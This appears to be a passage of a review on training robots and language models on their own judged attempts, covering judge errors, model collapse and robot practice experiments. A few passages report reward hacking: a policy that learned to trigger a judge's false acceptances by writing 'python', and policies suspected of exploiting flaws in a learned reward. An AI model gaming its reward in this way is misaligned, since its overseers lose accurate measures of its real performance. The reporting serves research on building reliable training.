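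In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of training language models with imperfect judges, mostly by reinforcement learning. They similarly concluded that random errors mainly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one study, flipping the verdicts on 40% of questions reduced a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 76% to 72%, although a different model collapsed at 30%. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a judge that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" drove accuracy from 86% to below 1%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse, because using it earned less reward than answering correctly. In another study, five of ten training runs with a model as the judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

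Judges can also become less accurate as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Testing a judge once, on attempts by the first policy, may therefore overestimate its later accuracy.

### Judges that prefer one good method to another

A judge can narrow a policy even if it never accepts a failure. Suppose it accepts 90% of successful rim grips but only 80% of successful hole grips, perhaps because the hand covers more of the hook. The ratio of rim grips to hole grips then grows by 12.5% each round. If the two grips start out equally common, rim grips outnumber hole grips by nine to one after 19 rounds.

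In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied the general case, in which a model generates K samples, a judge picks one with a probability that rises with its reward, and the next model trains on the chosen samples. They proved that the average reward increases to the highest level the first model could reach, at a rate that depends on how much the rewards vary, and that this variation then vanishes. Everything below the top level is lost, including methods that might have been useful elsewhere. In the ideal case, with unlimited samples, options tied for the top reward keep their original proportions.

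Their experiments used a generator of small images in ten categories. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and scores from a trained image classifier were used to select 2,500 for the next round of training. When the score measured resemblance to an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost nothing but aeroplanes. When it measured the classifier's confidence in its predicted category, the sizes of the categories still became steadily more unequal, although this score was not designed to favour any of them. Mixing real photographs into the training data kept the categories roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

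Ferbach and colleagues also proved that a model can move only a limited distance from the original data if that data stays in the mixture, but the proof holds only for modest amounts of selected data. If the judge picks the best of four samples, selected samples must make up less than a quarter of the mixture. The half-and-half mixture that Mirchandani and colleagues use for their robots would fall just outside the guarantee even if the judge picked the better of two.

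Retained demonstrations can also suppress lookalikes, because people do not demonstrate them. In the example above, a lookalike gains about 5.6% a round on real successes, so it dies out if demonstrations have a weight above about 5.3%. With a worse judge that accepted only 60% of real successes but still 95% of lookalikes, a 10% weight on demonstrations would leave lookalikes at 73% of the robot's attempts. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found a comparable limit for image generators. Adding real images moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount could not make up for someone deliberately selecting bad images.

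### Copying errors that accumulate

Even with plentiful recordings and a perfect judge, a network reproduces its training data only approximately. If each new policy takes 1% longer than the recordings it learned from, attempts take 64% longer after 50 rounds. Random errors also build up, but more slowly. If each policy places the roll about a millimetre from where its predecessor did, in a random direction along the hook, the typical distance from the starting point after 25 rounds is five millimetres. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters, with any bias in the training procedure adding a steady drift.

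Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two causes of poor fit. First, the network may be unable to represent the data. For example, a policy that can learn only one average movement will reach for the middle of the roll after being shown one grip on the left and one on the right. On its own, this error appears in the first round, and later rounds only repeat it. Second, the learning procedure can introduce a new error in every round.

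The judge limits some of these errors. If the roll falls whenever it is more than five millimetres off, the filter removes those attempts, so the policy's error can't grow much beyond that. The judge doesn't limit slowness, force, noise or the arm's path unless it measures them. Copying errors therefore lead most easily to drift in whatever the judge doesn't measure. Restarting each round from the same pre-trained model doesn't prevent this, because the slowness is in the recordings.

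*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes programming agents trained on attempts that a student model began and an expert took over. The training set included only attempts that passed every software test, but some of these still contained long loops in which the student read a file piece by piece. Because the loops consisted of many nearly identical actions, they had a large influence on supervised training, and including them severely degraded the new model. The remedy was a second filter, which removed any attempt that repeated the same action three times in a row or issued 20 consecutive commands to read files.

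### Replacing old data or adding to it

Much of the theory about these effects comes from a debate over model collapse, the deterioration of generative models that train on text or images from earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues, who brought it to wide attention, proved that if each generation trains only on samples from the previous one, a model of a finite set of options ends up producing a single option. A fitted bell curve likewise shrinks to zero width while its centre drifts from its true value.

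In the main experiment, a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, and each later generation trained on text that the previous one had written. No judge screened that text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when no original text remained in the data. It rose only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text. The models generated text with beam search, which favours likely wording, so this method probably caused some of the narrowing.

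Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to old instead of replacing it. They compared the two in linear regression, where each model fits a line to noisy predictions from earlier models. If c is the error after the first fit on real data, then after n fits

error when replacing = c × n

error when adding = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

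When each round's data replace the previous data, the noise from every round adds its full squared error, c. When data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the collection, so its noise adds only c/i². The total never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. The larger collection explains only part of this difference. If each round replaces everything with an equally large collection from the newest model alone, the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

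Small language models trained on simple children's stories behaved as the theory predicts. Replacing the original stories with generated ones raised prediction error in every configuration, while adding generated stories to the originals did not. Adding generated images slowed the decline of image generators trained on faces but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. None of these experiments used a judge.

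Keeping old data has a drawback for an agent that does not arise in this work, because the agent's old attempts come from worse policies. The table compares four ways of assembling the training data, using two examples. The diversity column uses the two equally good grips, with 50 new recordings a round. The success columns use the unequal grips from earlier, where grip A succeeds 90% of the time and grip B 40%, and the demonstrators chose A 20% of the time.

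| Training data in each round | Diversity left after 34 rounds | Success rate after 5 rounds | Success rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attempts only | 50% | 87% | 90% |
| Newest attempts, with 10% weight on demonstrations | 92% | 80% | 83% |
| Newest attempts, with 50% weight on demonstrations | 99% | 60% | 60% |
| All demonstrations and accepted attempts so far | 99% | 63% | 90%, but very slowly |

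Demonstrations limit every departure from what people did, improvements as well as mistakes. In this example, giving them a small weight preserves most of the diversity but loses a moderate amount of the possible gain, while giving them half the weight prevents most of that gain. Labelling attempts by quality, as advantage conditioning does, is one way to keep old data without training the policy to imitate the worst of it.

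*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) used the cautious approach. It ran filtered behaviour cloning for 20 rounds of 20 attempts, keeping every attempt that reached the goal and including the expert demonstrations in every round. The success rate rose early and then levelled off. Either accumulated old data or a lack of better actions to discover could cause such a plateau. If the developers had kept only the newest attempts, the expected diversity between two equally good methods would have fallen by at least 64% over the 20 rounds.

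*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. For example, a model that gets slightly worse and then stabilises has collapsed by one definition but not by another. The paper also showed that the growing error in the bell-curve proof comes from drift in the curve's centre, not from the loss of rare cases. It argues that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on deleting all earlier data, which developers of large language models do not do, but that the disappearance of rare cases remains a real danger. Deletion is a more realistic assumption for agents such as the robots of Mirchandani and colleagues, which train on the demonstrations and only their newest attempts.

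*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives an exact condition for the bell-curve model when data accumulate and nobody can tell real samples from generated ones. The condition uses the real fraction of each new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the whole collection. The model converges to the truth if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit. Any constant fraction of fresh real data is enough, even 1%. A fraction that shrinks slowly is also enough, but with equal batches, a fraction that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, is too small. The estimate of the centre improves at the best possible rate while less than half of each batch is generated. Beyond that, the larger the generated share, the more slowly the estimate improves.

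When several models learn from one another, whether one collapses also depends on where the others get their data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents the models as a network with an arrow from each source of data to each learner. A model collapses if any of its data comes from a model with no chain of arrows leading to it from a stable source, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. This happens even if the first model also learns from a stable source. If the result extends to fleets of robots that share recordings, one robot that trains only on its own unfiltered attempts could degrade others that still use demonstrations.

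### What an environment changes

These theorems assume the original data is correct and count any departure from it as error. However, an agent is supposed to depart from its demonstrations when it finds a better way to do the task. The theorems can therefore show how far a policy might move from the demonstrations, but not whether it gets worse at the task as a result.

Each attempt also gives an agent information that its own network did not supply. When the arm lets go, the roll either hangs or falls, whatever the policy predicted. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) draws the same distinction for programming models. Checks that compile or run a program agree with its true correctness, unlike the model's own review. New situations also help. In Feng and colleagues' news experiment, Llama-2 improved by training on summaries it had written and selected itself. They attribute the improvement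 to the articles, most of which the model had not seen in training. The tape robot likewise has new starting positions in every round, even when its movements are familiar.

This information reaches the policy only through the recordings and the judge's verdict. A verdict of success or failure carries at most one bit, so 50 attempts supply at most 50 bits about what works. The policy can use them to correct a placement error that makes the roll fall, but not to decide which of two equally reliable grips to preserve or to correct slowness that the judge does not measure. In these respects, therefore, the arithmetic of chance losses and copying errors applies to an agent as it does to a text generator. Practice also provides no fresh information about how people do the task. Under Turgeman and Tirer's condition, retained demonstrations are old data, and only new ones would count as fresh.

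Agents are worse off than the models in the theory in one respect, because their actions also affect which inputs they record. Gerstgrasser and colleagues give every generation the same inputs, so only the answers deteriorate. A robot that no longer uses the hole grip also stops recording what happens after the gripper goes through the hole. If a later task requires that grip, the robot's recent data will contain neither the movement nor the situations that follow it.

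## Robot experiments: copying one's own successes or collecting more demonstrations

In theory, filtered behaviour cloning should help any robot that sometimes succeeds, but a developer can't tell from the theory whether a night of practice would help more than another hour of demonstrations. Mirchandani and colleagues compared the two on seven tasks, using more than 10,000 real-world attempts and over 100 hours of autonomous collection. Practice usually helped a little, but usually less than collecting more demonstrations. They had to drop several tasks that would have been more useful before running the comparison, because a robot could not practise them without constant human attention.

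### Preparing a robot to practise alone

The researchers first considered having a robot fold laundry. Clothes vary so much in shape and starting position that a policy would need a great many demonstrations before it had any successes to copy, so they narrowed the task to folding a single sock in half. After 250 demonstrations, the policy succeeded about 30% of the time.

The folded sock was then hard to judge. Rules based on its shape and area had false positive and false negative rates of around 20%. The researchers next trained a classifier on 200 demonstrations and about 700 of the robot's own attempts, which they labelled by hand, but it still misjudged 10% to 20% of new examples. One common failure was a sock folded twice into a Z, which is hard to recognise without depth information. Switching to a shorter, stiffer sock and a table surface with more friction did not eliminate these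 cases.

Success at hanging an oven mitt on a hook was easier to judge because the pixel check from the tape task also worked for it. But the success rate of one fixed policy fell substantially over 600 attempts in a day, then recovered after the mitt was left unused for several hours. The researchers suspect that constant handling bent the cloth slightly out of shape. A policy tested in the afternoon could therefore look worse than an equally good one tested in the morning.

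The mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts, so the researchers attached a string that let the robot pull it back. Without such a fix, a person has to keep watch, because a robot whose resets fail 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 300 attempts overnight without getting stuck.

The researchers settled on two real tasks with rigid objects, hanging a roll of tape and fitting a plastic nut over a peg, and added five simulated tasks, where judging and resetting are automatic. They hoped that mixing demonstrations with practice would reduce the total human effort, but the effort needed for a given success rate levelled off. *Physical AI*, which cites their study, concludes that autonomous collection moves some of the work from giving demonstrations to building and supervising the environment.

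Some of that work now takes less human time. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests robot policies around the clock. For each new task, a person collects about 1,000 images of successes and failures to train a success classifier, and about 100 demonstrations of putting the scene back to train a reset policy. This takes one to three hours. The system then ran drawer tasks for 24 hours, completing about 850 attempts with three human interventions. It also handled a cloth-folding task. In a sample of 50 attempts at another task, it wrongly counted three as successes after failed resets. The robot's motors also overheated after about eight hours and its scores fell, so the operators now pause it for 20 minutes every six hours.

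Zhou and colleagues built the system for testing, but training by practice needs the same judge and resets. The reset policy alone takes more demonstrations than the 20 to 50 that Mirchandani and colleagues used to teach the tape task itself. For a simple task, a developer could use the set-up time to collect demonstrations of the task instead.

A judge that worked on any task would save some of this effort. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.50. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact. If a judge correctly labels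 60% of successes and 60% of failures, and the policy succeeds 30% of the time, only 39% of the attempts the judge accepts will be real successes.

The best models also tended to label ambiguous attempts as successes. Systematic errors like this let failures that look like successes into the training data. Cropping the images to the part of the scene that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general-purpose ones.

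### Practice against more demonstrations

Mirchandani and colleagues trained each policy from scratch on either a smaller or a larger set of demonstrations. The policy then attempted the task until it had succeeded a set number of times. A short program detected successes on the real tasks, and the simulator detected them on the others. They then produced a new policy with one round of filtered behaviour cloning, in which demonstrations made up half of each batch. They measured success over 100 attempts on each real task and 200 on each simulated one.

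The table shows what practice added to the smaller set of demonstrations, and what the larger set achieved without practice. Numbers in brackets are the robot's own successes in the training data.

| Task | Demonstrations, smaller and larger set | Smaller set alone | With some practice | With more practice | Larger set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape on hook (real) | 20, 50 | 44% | 55% (40) | 46% (320) | 80% |
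| Nut on peg (real) | 50, 100 | 44% | 58% (100) | 64% (250) | 53% |
| Square nut on peg | 10, 50 | 15.5% | 22% (100) | 16% (500) | 44.5% |
| Soup can in basket | 2, 5 | 16.5% | 33.5% (50) | 45.5% (100) | 54.5% |
| Book in caddy | 2, 5 | 40.5% | 30.5% (50) | 33% (100) | 51.5% |
| Stacked bowls | 2, 5 | 50.5% | 59.5% (50) | 54% (100) | 83% |
| Red mug on plate | 2, 5 | 58% | 80% (50) | 82.5% (100) | 79% |

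The paper reports an average gain of 10% to 20% from practice. In the table, the first batch of the robot's own successes raises the success rate by about 10 points on average, and the larger batch does hardly any better. The larger set of demonstrations raises it by about 25 points. On the tape task, 30 more demonstrations added 36 points, while 320 of the robot's own successes added 2. The researchers conclude that extra human data is significantly better than even ten times as much autonomous data.

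That conclusion does not hold for the mug or the real nut, where practice did at least as well as the larger set of demonstrations. Some of the other differences could also be due to chance. A success rate near 50% over 100 attempts has a margin of error of about 10 points, and 50 more demonstrations added nine points on the real nut.

Practice helped less when the policy started from the larger set of demonstrations. The first batch of successes then raised the success rate by less than four percentage points on average, but lowered it from 44.5% to 38.5% on the square nut (the Square benchmark task) and from 83% to 76% on the bowls.

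Giving demonstrations half the weight could hold back improvement, as the previous section showed, but this does not seem to explain these results, because changing their share to 75% or 25% made no consistent difference. Training from scratch and continuing from the earlier policy gave similar results. A second type of network did worse overall on the tape task but followed the same pattern, rising from 26% to 32% with 40 of its own successes and falling back to 27% with more.

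Repeated rounds, each using the demonstrations and only the newest successes, had mixed effects. They helped most on the soup can, where the success rate of a policy that started from two demonstrations rose from 16.5% to 45.5%, 60% and then 78%, well above what five demonstrations achieved without practice. A policy that started from five demonstrations reached 84% after one round and then stopped improving. On the real tasks, success rose by about 10 percentage points after the first round, but after the second, the tape task lost half of that gain and the nut task lost all of it.

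On Square, the success rate of a policy that started from 50 demonstrations fell from 44.5% to 35% over four rounds. In the later attempts for which the researchers report it, the robot still moved the nut at least 94% of the time, so most failures came when it tried to fit the nut over the peg. The researchers suspect that small variations in the copied movements matter most at this tight step. If so, copying errors built up between rounds on Square, although the final drop is only just larger than chance would explain.

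### Using failures to choose what to demonstrate

Failed attempts show which starting positions the policy handles badly, even if their movements are not worth copying. Mirchandani and colleagues recorded the starting positions of failed attempts on Square and the tape task, then had a person give complete demonstrations from similar positions. These demonstrations helped more than the same number from random positions, though on Square the advantage shrank as the number grew. They also helped more than any other data the team tried adding.

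Letting the policy practise from the same difficult positions worked no better than ordinary practice. It could add only the occasional success it already managed, whereas a person could demonstrate the movement it lacked. A developer can therefore use a limited amount of practice to decide which demonstrations to collect.

The researchers also tried learning from the failures directly, with a method called IDQL, in which a value function helps choose among several possible movements. This did no better than copying the successes. They suggest the robot made too few attempts for the method to learn accurate values from camera images.

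### Robotic chess with a pretrained model

Most of these policies learned one task at a time, and all started from scratch. A network already trained on many robots and tasks might learn more from its own attempts. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, by Matěj Kripner and Milan Straka, tests this with π0.5, a pretrained model from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robot must move a chess king between two squares given only by name in the instruction, such as e4 and a5. A grasp a few millimetres off topples the piece.

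All the experiments on the robot's own attempts took place in simulation. The demonstrations came from a program that imitates a human operator's errors and corrections. After training on 1,000 of them, the policy succeeded 32% of the time. Kripner and Straka recorded 1,000 of its attempts, and the simulator counted an attempt as a success if the king ended up upright in the target square and the arm returned to rest. They then trained new policies from the pretrained model on all the demonstrations plus recorded attempts, and compared them with a policy trained for equally long on the demonstrations alone.

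The experiments tested filtered behaviour cloning and three versions of advantage conditioning. The first version labelled each moment of an attempt with a value function. The second did the same, but never used a value function to label attempts that function had been trained on. The third labelled every moment of a success as good and of a failure as bad.

In another test, an automatic coach monitored the simulation and handed control to the demonstration program when the king tilted, a grasp missed, or a short look-ahead predicted that the king would topple. The table gives success rates over 1,000 attempts, and each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

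| Data added to the 1,000 demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Successful attempts only | 32.9% |
| All attempts, labelled by a value function | 30.0% |
| All attempts, labelled by a value function trained on other attempts | 31.3% |
| All attempts, labelled by outcome | 29.8% |
| Coached attempts, labelled by a value function | 34.7% |
| Successful coached attempts only | 28.9% |

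The coached policy with advantage labels beat plain cloning here, but on an easier set of moves it scored 46% to plain cloning's 50%. With longer training, filtered cloning led 34% to 32%. Kripner and Straka also tried residual reinforcement learning, in which a small extra network learns by trial and error to adjust the frozen policy's chosen joint angles by up to three degrees. Four runs produced no measurable improvement.

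The advantage labels did affect behaviour. The policy trained on outcome labels succeeded 30% of the time when asked for good actions, 26% with no label and 24% when asked for bad ones. It had learned to tell better behaviour from worse, but even when asked for good actions it only matched plain cloning. In the version with a value function, the labels were quite loose, marking 48% of the moments in failed attempts as good.

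The success rate rose from 32% with 1,000 demonstrations to 40% with about 3,200 and 60% with 10,000. These gains took thousands of extra demonstrations, whereas a policy that succeeds 32% of the time produces only about 320 successes in 1,000 attempts. Interpolating between the results for 1,000 and 3,200 demonstrations suggests that 320 more would have added about two percentage points, and filtered cloning added two or three. The robot's own successes may therefore have been about as useful as the same number of demonstrations, but too few to produce an effect larger than the margin of error.

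A larger experiment added 10,000 attempts to 10,000 demonstrations. At 79,000 training updates, the policy with outcome labels scored 46%, against 48% for cloning alone. Any benefit was very unlikely to show up this early in training. The network needs about 165,000 updates to go through the 10,000 demonstrations once, and in the study's other results, a larger set of demonstrations has no advantage until training has gone through the smaller set at least once.

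The experiments also left out parts of Amin and colleagues' original advantage-conditioning method, including human corrections and the use of advantage labels during pretraining. Each result comes from a single training run. With 10,000 demonstrations, the model scored 60.2% with pretraining on robot data and 59.5% without it, so that pretraining may have mattered little for this task. The study is therefore good evidence that practice does not automatically improve a large pretrained model, but weak evidence that practice cannot improve one.

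### Why a robot's own successes add so little

Mirchandani and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gains. Much of the data may be redundant, because the policy repeats movements it has already learned. Keeping only successful attempts may also overrepresent situations the policy already handles well, since those produce most of the successes.

Their own experiments give some support to the first explanation. They gave more weight to moments that seemed novel, measured by disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. This helped a little with few demonstrations, helped more with a medium number, and slightly lowered performance with many. The researchers call the result inconclusive, but they also found they could often drop much of the robot's own data without lowering performance.

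Successes in unfamiliar conditions were more useful than extra successes in the original ones. With 50 demonstrations, the tape robot hung a roll of a different colour 27% of the time. Adding 50 of its own successes with that roll raised this to 51%. Adding 50 successes from starting positions outside the original range raised the success rate from 13% to 23% there, and from 80% to 90% within the original range. Adding 40 successes under the original conditions had left the rate within that range at 80%. Collecting successes in unfamiliar conditions requires someone to change the conditions and a policy that already succeeds in them occasionally.

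In *SIME*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations more directly. They trained a policy on 20 demonstrations of a simulated task with a can, then ran it ten times from each of 1,000 starting positions. From about 91% of the positions, the ten attempts either all succeeded or all failed, and from about 32% they all failed. More practice shows the policy nothing new about how to succeed where it always succeeds, and gives it no successes to copy where it always fails. Russo's formula also predicts little gain, because the chance of success hardly varied among the policy's own actions.

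The researchers then varied the policy's behaviour during practice by adding random noise to its internal representation of its observations. They faded the noise out as the network refined each movement. The policy's average success rate during practice fell by about 8%, but the share of positions from which it never succeeded fell from 32% to 21%.

They used the successes from this more varied practice to test the filter. The simulator recorded which attempts succeeded, and they trained new policies by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations and the selected successes. The starting success rate was 65.8%. Adding all 310 successes raised it to 70.8%, while adding 40 chosen at random raised it only to 67.2%. Adding 40 from positions where the policy failed more than half the time raised it to 72.9%. Those 40 difficult successes were at least as useful as all 310. Finding them took repeated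 attempts from identical positions, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a real table.

With the added noise, the policy continued to improve over several rounds, whereas without it the gains shrank after the first round and in some cases disappeared. On a real cup-stacking task, the success rate rose from 34% to 48% after ordinary practice and to 74% after more varied practice, over 50 attempts each. Adding noise directly to the robot's movements, however, lowered success on the can task to 59.1%. A follow-up, *SOE* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), confined the variation to a compact set of learned features relevant to the task. One round raised success on real tasks by an average of 50.8% relative to the starting policy.

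A pretrained policy can also keep much of its original behaviour after training on its own successes. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* gave π0.5 a single demonstration of each of ten long simulated tasks. Filtered behaviour cloning, with success determined by the simulator and the demonstration kept in the training data, raised the average success rate from 33.5% to 39.0%. On three kitchen tasks, the rate rose from 22% to 34%. At one critical moment where the policy tended to fail, the movements it proposed after filtered cloning were still close to its original ones.

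On the same ten tasks, residual reinforcement learning guided by a value function reached 91.2%, and at that critical moment it produced a very different movement, which succeeded. By contrast, residual learning failed in the chess study, which limited adjustments to three degrees and used a different learning algorithm.

Recordings made by a robot can train a policy about as well as demonstrations. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), a system in which an AI agent directs a robot policy collected attempts at 50 simulated tasks. A separate π0.5 policy trained on selected recordings from this system succeeded 55.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for one trained on the same number of expert demonstrations. As in expert iteration, the successes came from a system more capable than the policy that learned from them.

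### A failure at one task as a demonstration of another

Relabelling can also use failures when a robot knows many tasks. *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement* (Singh, Jang and colleagues, 2020) used a failed attempt at one task as a demonstration of whatever the robot had actually done.

The policy takes a recording of a task as its instruction and attempts the same task with the objects in new positions. It first trained on 800 human demonstrations, four for each of 200 simulated tasks, while a second part of the network learned to represent each recording as a list of numbers, with similar lists for recordings of the same task. The robot then made 60,000 attempts in 150 scenes. A judge checked only whether the robot had done anything useful in each attempt, and about 8,200 attempts passed.

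The method next paired accepted attempts that had very similar lists and treated each pair as two demonstrations of one task. During training, one recording served as the instruction and the other supplied the actions to copy, so nobody had to name the task. The human demonstrations stayed in the training data.

After one round, the policy succeeded in 32.7% of attempts on 40 tasks it had never practised, a 36.8% relative improvement over training on the demonstrations alone. Pairing the attempts by their true tasks would have given 33.7%, so automatic matching lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. The relabelled attempts improved this policy, although the relabelling methods that Eysenbach and colleagues later analysed can make a policy worse.

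The first 10,000 attempts brought the largest gain, and improvement then levelled off, as it often did in single-task practice. The yes-or-no question also had to be answered 60,000 times. This is easy in a simulator that can check the outcome, but would take a person over 80 hours at five seconds per attempt. Singh and colleagues did not test how much the policy would have improved if people had spent that time on more demonstrations.

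## Robot experiments: practice with learned rewards, guidance and helpers

A robot that copies only its own successes mostly reinforces what it can already do, and it learns nothing from attempts that fail only at the end. Some researchers have replaced the single success-or-failure label for each attempt with a learned reward for every step. Others have used guidance, a small helper network or an AI agent to improve the robot's behaviour during practice, then trained the policy on the improved recordings. Both approaches have produced larger gains than plain copying, and in some experiments practice improved a policy more than a large number of extra demonstrations did.

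### Rewarding each step toward the goal

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, started from PaLI, a Google model trained on images and text but no robot data. They then trained it on human demonstrations to predict the person's next action and the number of time steps left before the person reached the goal. A program can find the number of remaining steps by counting to the end of the recording, so nobody has to label it.

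Write d(o, g) for the predicted number of steps from camera image o to goal g. The reward for one step of practice is the fall in that prediction:

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

If the model predicts that the tape robot is 40 steps from finishing and then 37, the robot earns 3 points. If it then drops the roll and the prediction jumps to 60, it loses 23. The reward shows which step went wrong, while the pixel check at the hook shows only that the attempt failed. On real robots, the attempt also ends and counts as a success when the prediction is close to zero. The researchers found this more reliable than training the model to classify success directly.

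During practice, one frozen copy of the model supplies the rewards while another copy acts and learns using REINFORCE. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before it, so a reward ten steps away has about a third of its full weight. After every 16 updates, the system discards its recordings and collects new ones. Practice uses no demonstrations, so human data influences it only through the starting policy and the reward.

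The reward also tends to keep the robot in situations that the demonstrators handled well. If every step costs one point, −d is the score that a demonstrator could expect from a given situation. Call this V, and let γ be the discount factor of 0.9. The reward is then

r = (1 − γ) V(oₜ₊₁) + [γ V(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)].

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the part in brackets shaping. It makes feedback arrive sooner without changing which policy is best. The remaining part is higher wherever demonstrators could finish quickly. Suppose the roll is 30 predicted steps from the hook, and the robot can get it there in three quick movements by either of two routes. After each movement, the predicted number of steps left is 20, 10 and 0 on the first route, and 40, 20 and 0 on the second, where the roll tilts in a way that took demonstrators a long time to correct. Both routes earn 30 points without discounting,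 but with discounting the first earns 27.1 and the second 24.2.

This reward does not penalise unfamiliar actions, so the policy can become faster than the people it copied. In a toy navigation problem, the researchers built demonstrations that passed through five needless waypoints before heading for the target. The cloned policy reproduced the detours, but practice soon made its routes nearly direct. The protection depends on how accurate the predictions are, however. The researchers warn that failures unlike anything in the demonstrations are hard to score, particularly when no demonstrator recovered from one.

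### Practice against eight times the demonstrations

The main experiments used LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table to follow written instructions. The simulated version comes with 181,020 human demonstrations. About 47% of them involve pushing one block to another, the task the robots practised.

A policy cloned from a tenth of this dataset succeeded 45% of the time. About 850 practice attempts, which added 10% to the robot time, raised its success rate to 75%, averaged over three training runs. Cloning from eight times as many demonstrations of the same task, roughly 60,000 more, reached only 60% without practice.

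This looks like the opposite of what Mirchandani and colleagues found, but their policies had at most 100 demonstrations, so few that a few dozen more often helped a great deal. Ghasemipour and colleagues started with thousands, by which point more barely helped. The studies also used different learning rules and pretrained models, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

On real robots, practice added about 3% more episodes of the block-pushing task and raised the success rate from about 62–63% to 87–88%. Quadrupling the human data, from 20% to 80% of the real demonstrations, had barely changed the success rate before practice. Each experiment took about 20 hours, and one person looked after three or four robots. That person put back blocks that fell off the table and reshuffled any station that had gone several minutes without a reset, but did not label any attempts.

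A simulated two-armed task, fitting a peg into a socket, gave a similar result on a smaller scale. A policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice attempts outperformed one trained on 10,000 demonstrations and came close to one trained on 15,000. This saved robot time more than human time, because a small policy had generated all these demonstrations after training on 800 human ones. The simulator also had to add a bonus for success, because the camera images did not show whether the peg was all the way in.

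The researchers stopped each simulated run when success levelled off, and they report that the success rate can fall if training continues after success peaks. They suspect the policy begins to exploit flaws in the learned reward, but they did not establish the cause. A developer who uses this method therefore needs a measure of success separate from the learned reward to decide when to stop.

### Pretraining and an unfamiliar object

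A reward model needs to recognise progress in situations that its demonstrations only partly cover, and pretraining on images and text helped a great deal with this. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared three reward models, starting practice from the same kind of PaLI policy each time. The first reward model was PaLI itself, the second combined separately trained vision and language parts, and the third started from random weights. PaLI gave the best results and the third model the worst. Practice with the PaLI reward produced a better policy with 20% of the demonstrations than practice with the second model did with 80%. The third model gave erratic results and hardly any improvement when demonstrations were few.

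The chess study found that pretraining on robot data made almost no difference, but it varied the policy's pretraining and used 10,000 demonstrations of one task. The experiment here used general pretraining and tested the part of the system that judges progress.

The robots also practised a task absent from the demonstrations: pushing a plastic banana to various places on the table, with the blocks removed. A banana spins if the arm pushes it at the wrong point. The policy, which had already practised with blocks, succeeded about 63% of the time at first. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, it had learned to push at the middle or the tips and succeeded 85% of the time. In a related test, a policy and reward trained on real blocks were moved to the simulator, where practice raised success from 22% to 59%. Cloning from 80% of the simulator's own demonstrations gave the same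 success rate.

Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the banana result as the acquisition of a new skill. The policy did at least learn a new way of pushing that no person had demonstrated. But it could already do the task more than half the time before it practised, so the experiment does not show that practice works when a policy cannot do the task at all. Nobody tested how much eight hours of banana demonstrations would have helped.

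### Steering the policy back to familiar situations

Behaviour cloning can also remain the learning rule if the robot behaves better while it collects the data. *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) does this by steering a policy back toward its demonstrations when it strays. The policy generates each movement by refining random numbers step by step. A second network, the dynamics model, learns from the policy's successes and failures to predict the situation a movement will lead to. During the refinement, the system adjusts the movement so that the predicted situation comes closer to those in the demonstrations at the same phase of the task.

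The steering switches on only at intermediate distances from the demonstrations. It might spoil an already good movement close to them, and the dynamics model's predictions are unreliable far from them. The far limit mattered more. On one task, steering raised success by 4.4 points with both limits, but by only 1.4 points without the far limit.

The simulator then checks whether each attempt succeeded, and the policy trains on the successes and the original demonstrations. To test whether the steering itself mattered, the researchers trained other policies on the same number of unguided successes. The table gives success rates for policies trained from scratch on equal numbers of demonstrations and added successes.

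| Simulated task | Demonstrations | Demonstrations alone | Steering, no retraining | Retrained on unguided successes | Retrained on guided successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 15 | 49.2% | 50.1% | 57.6% | 67.6% |
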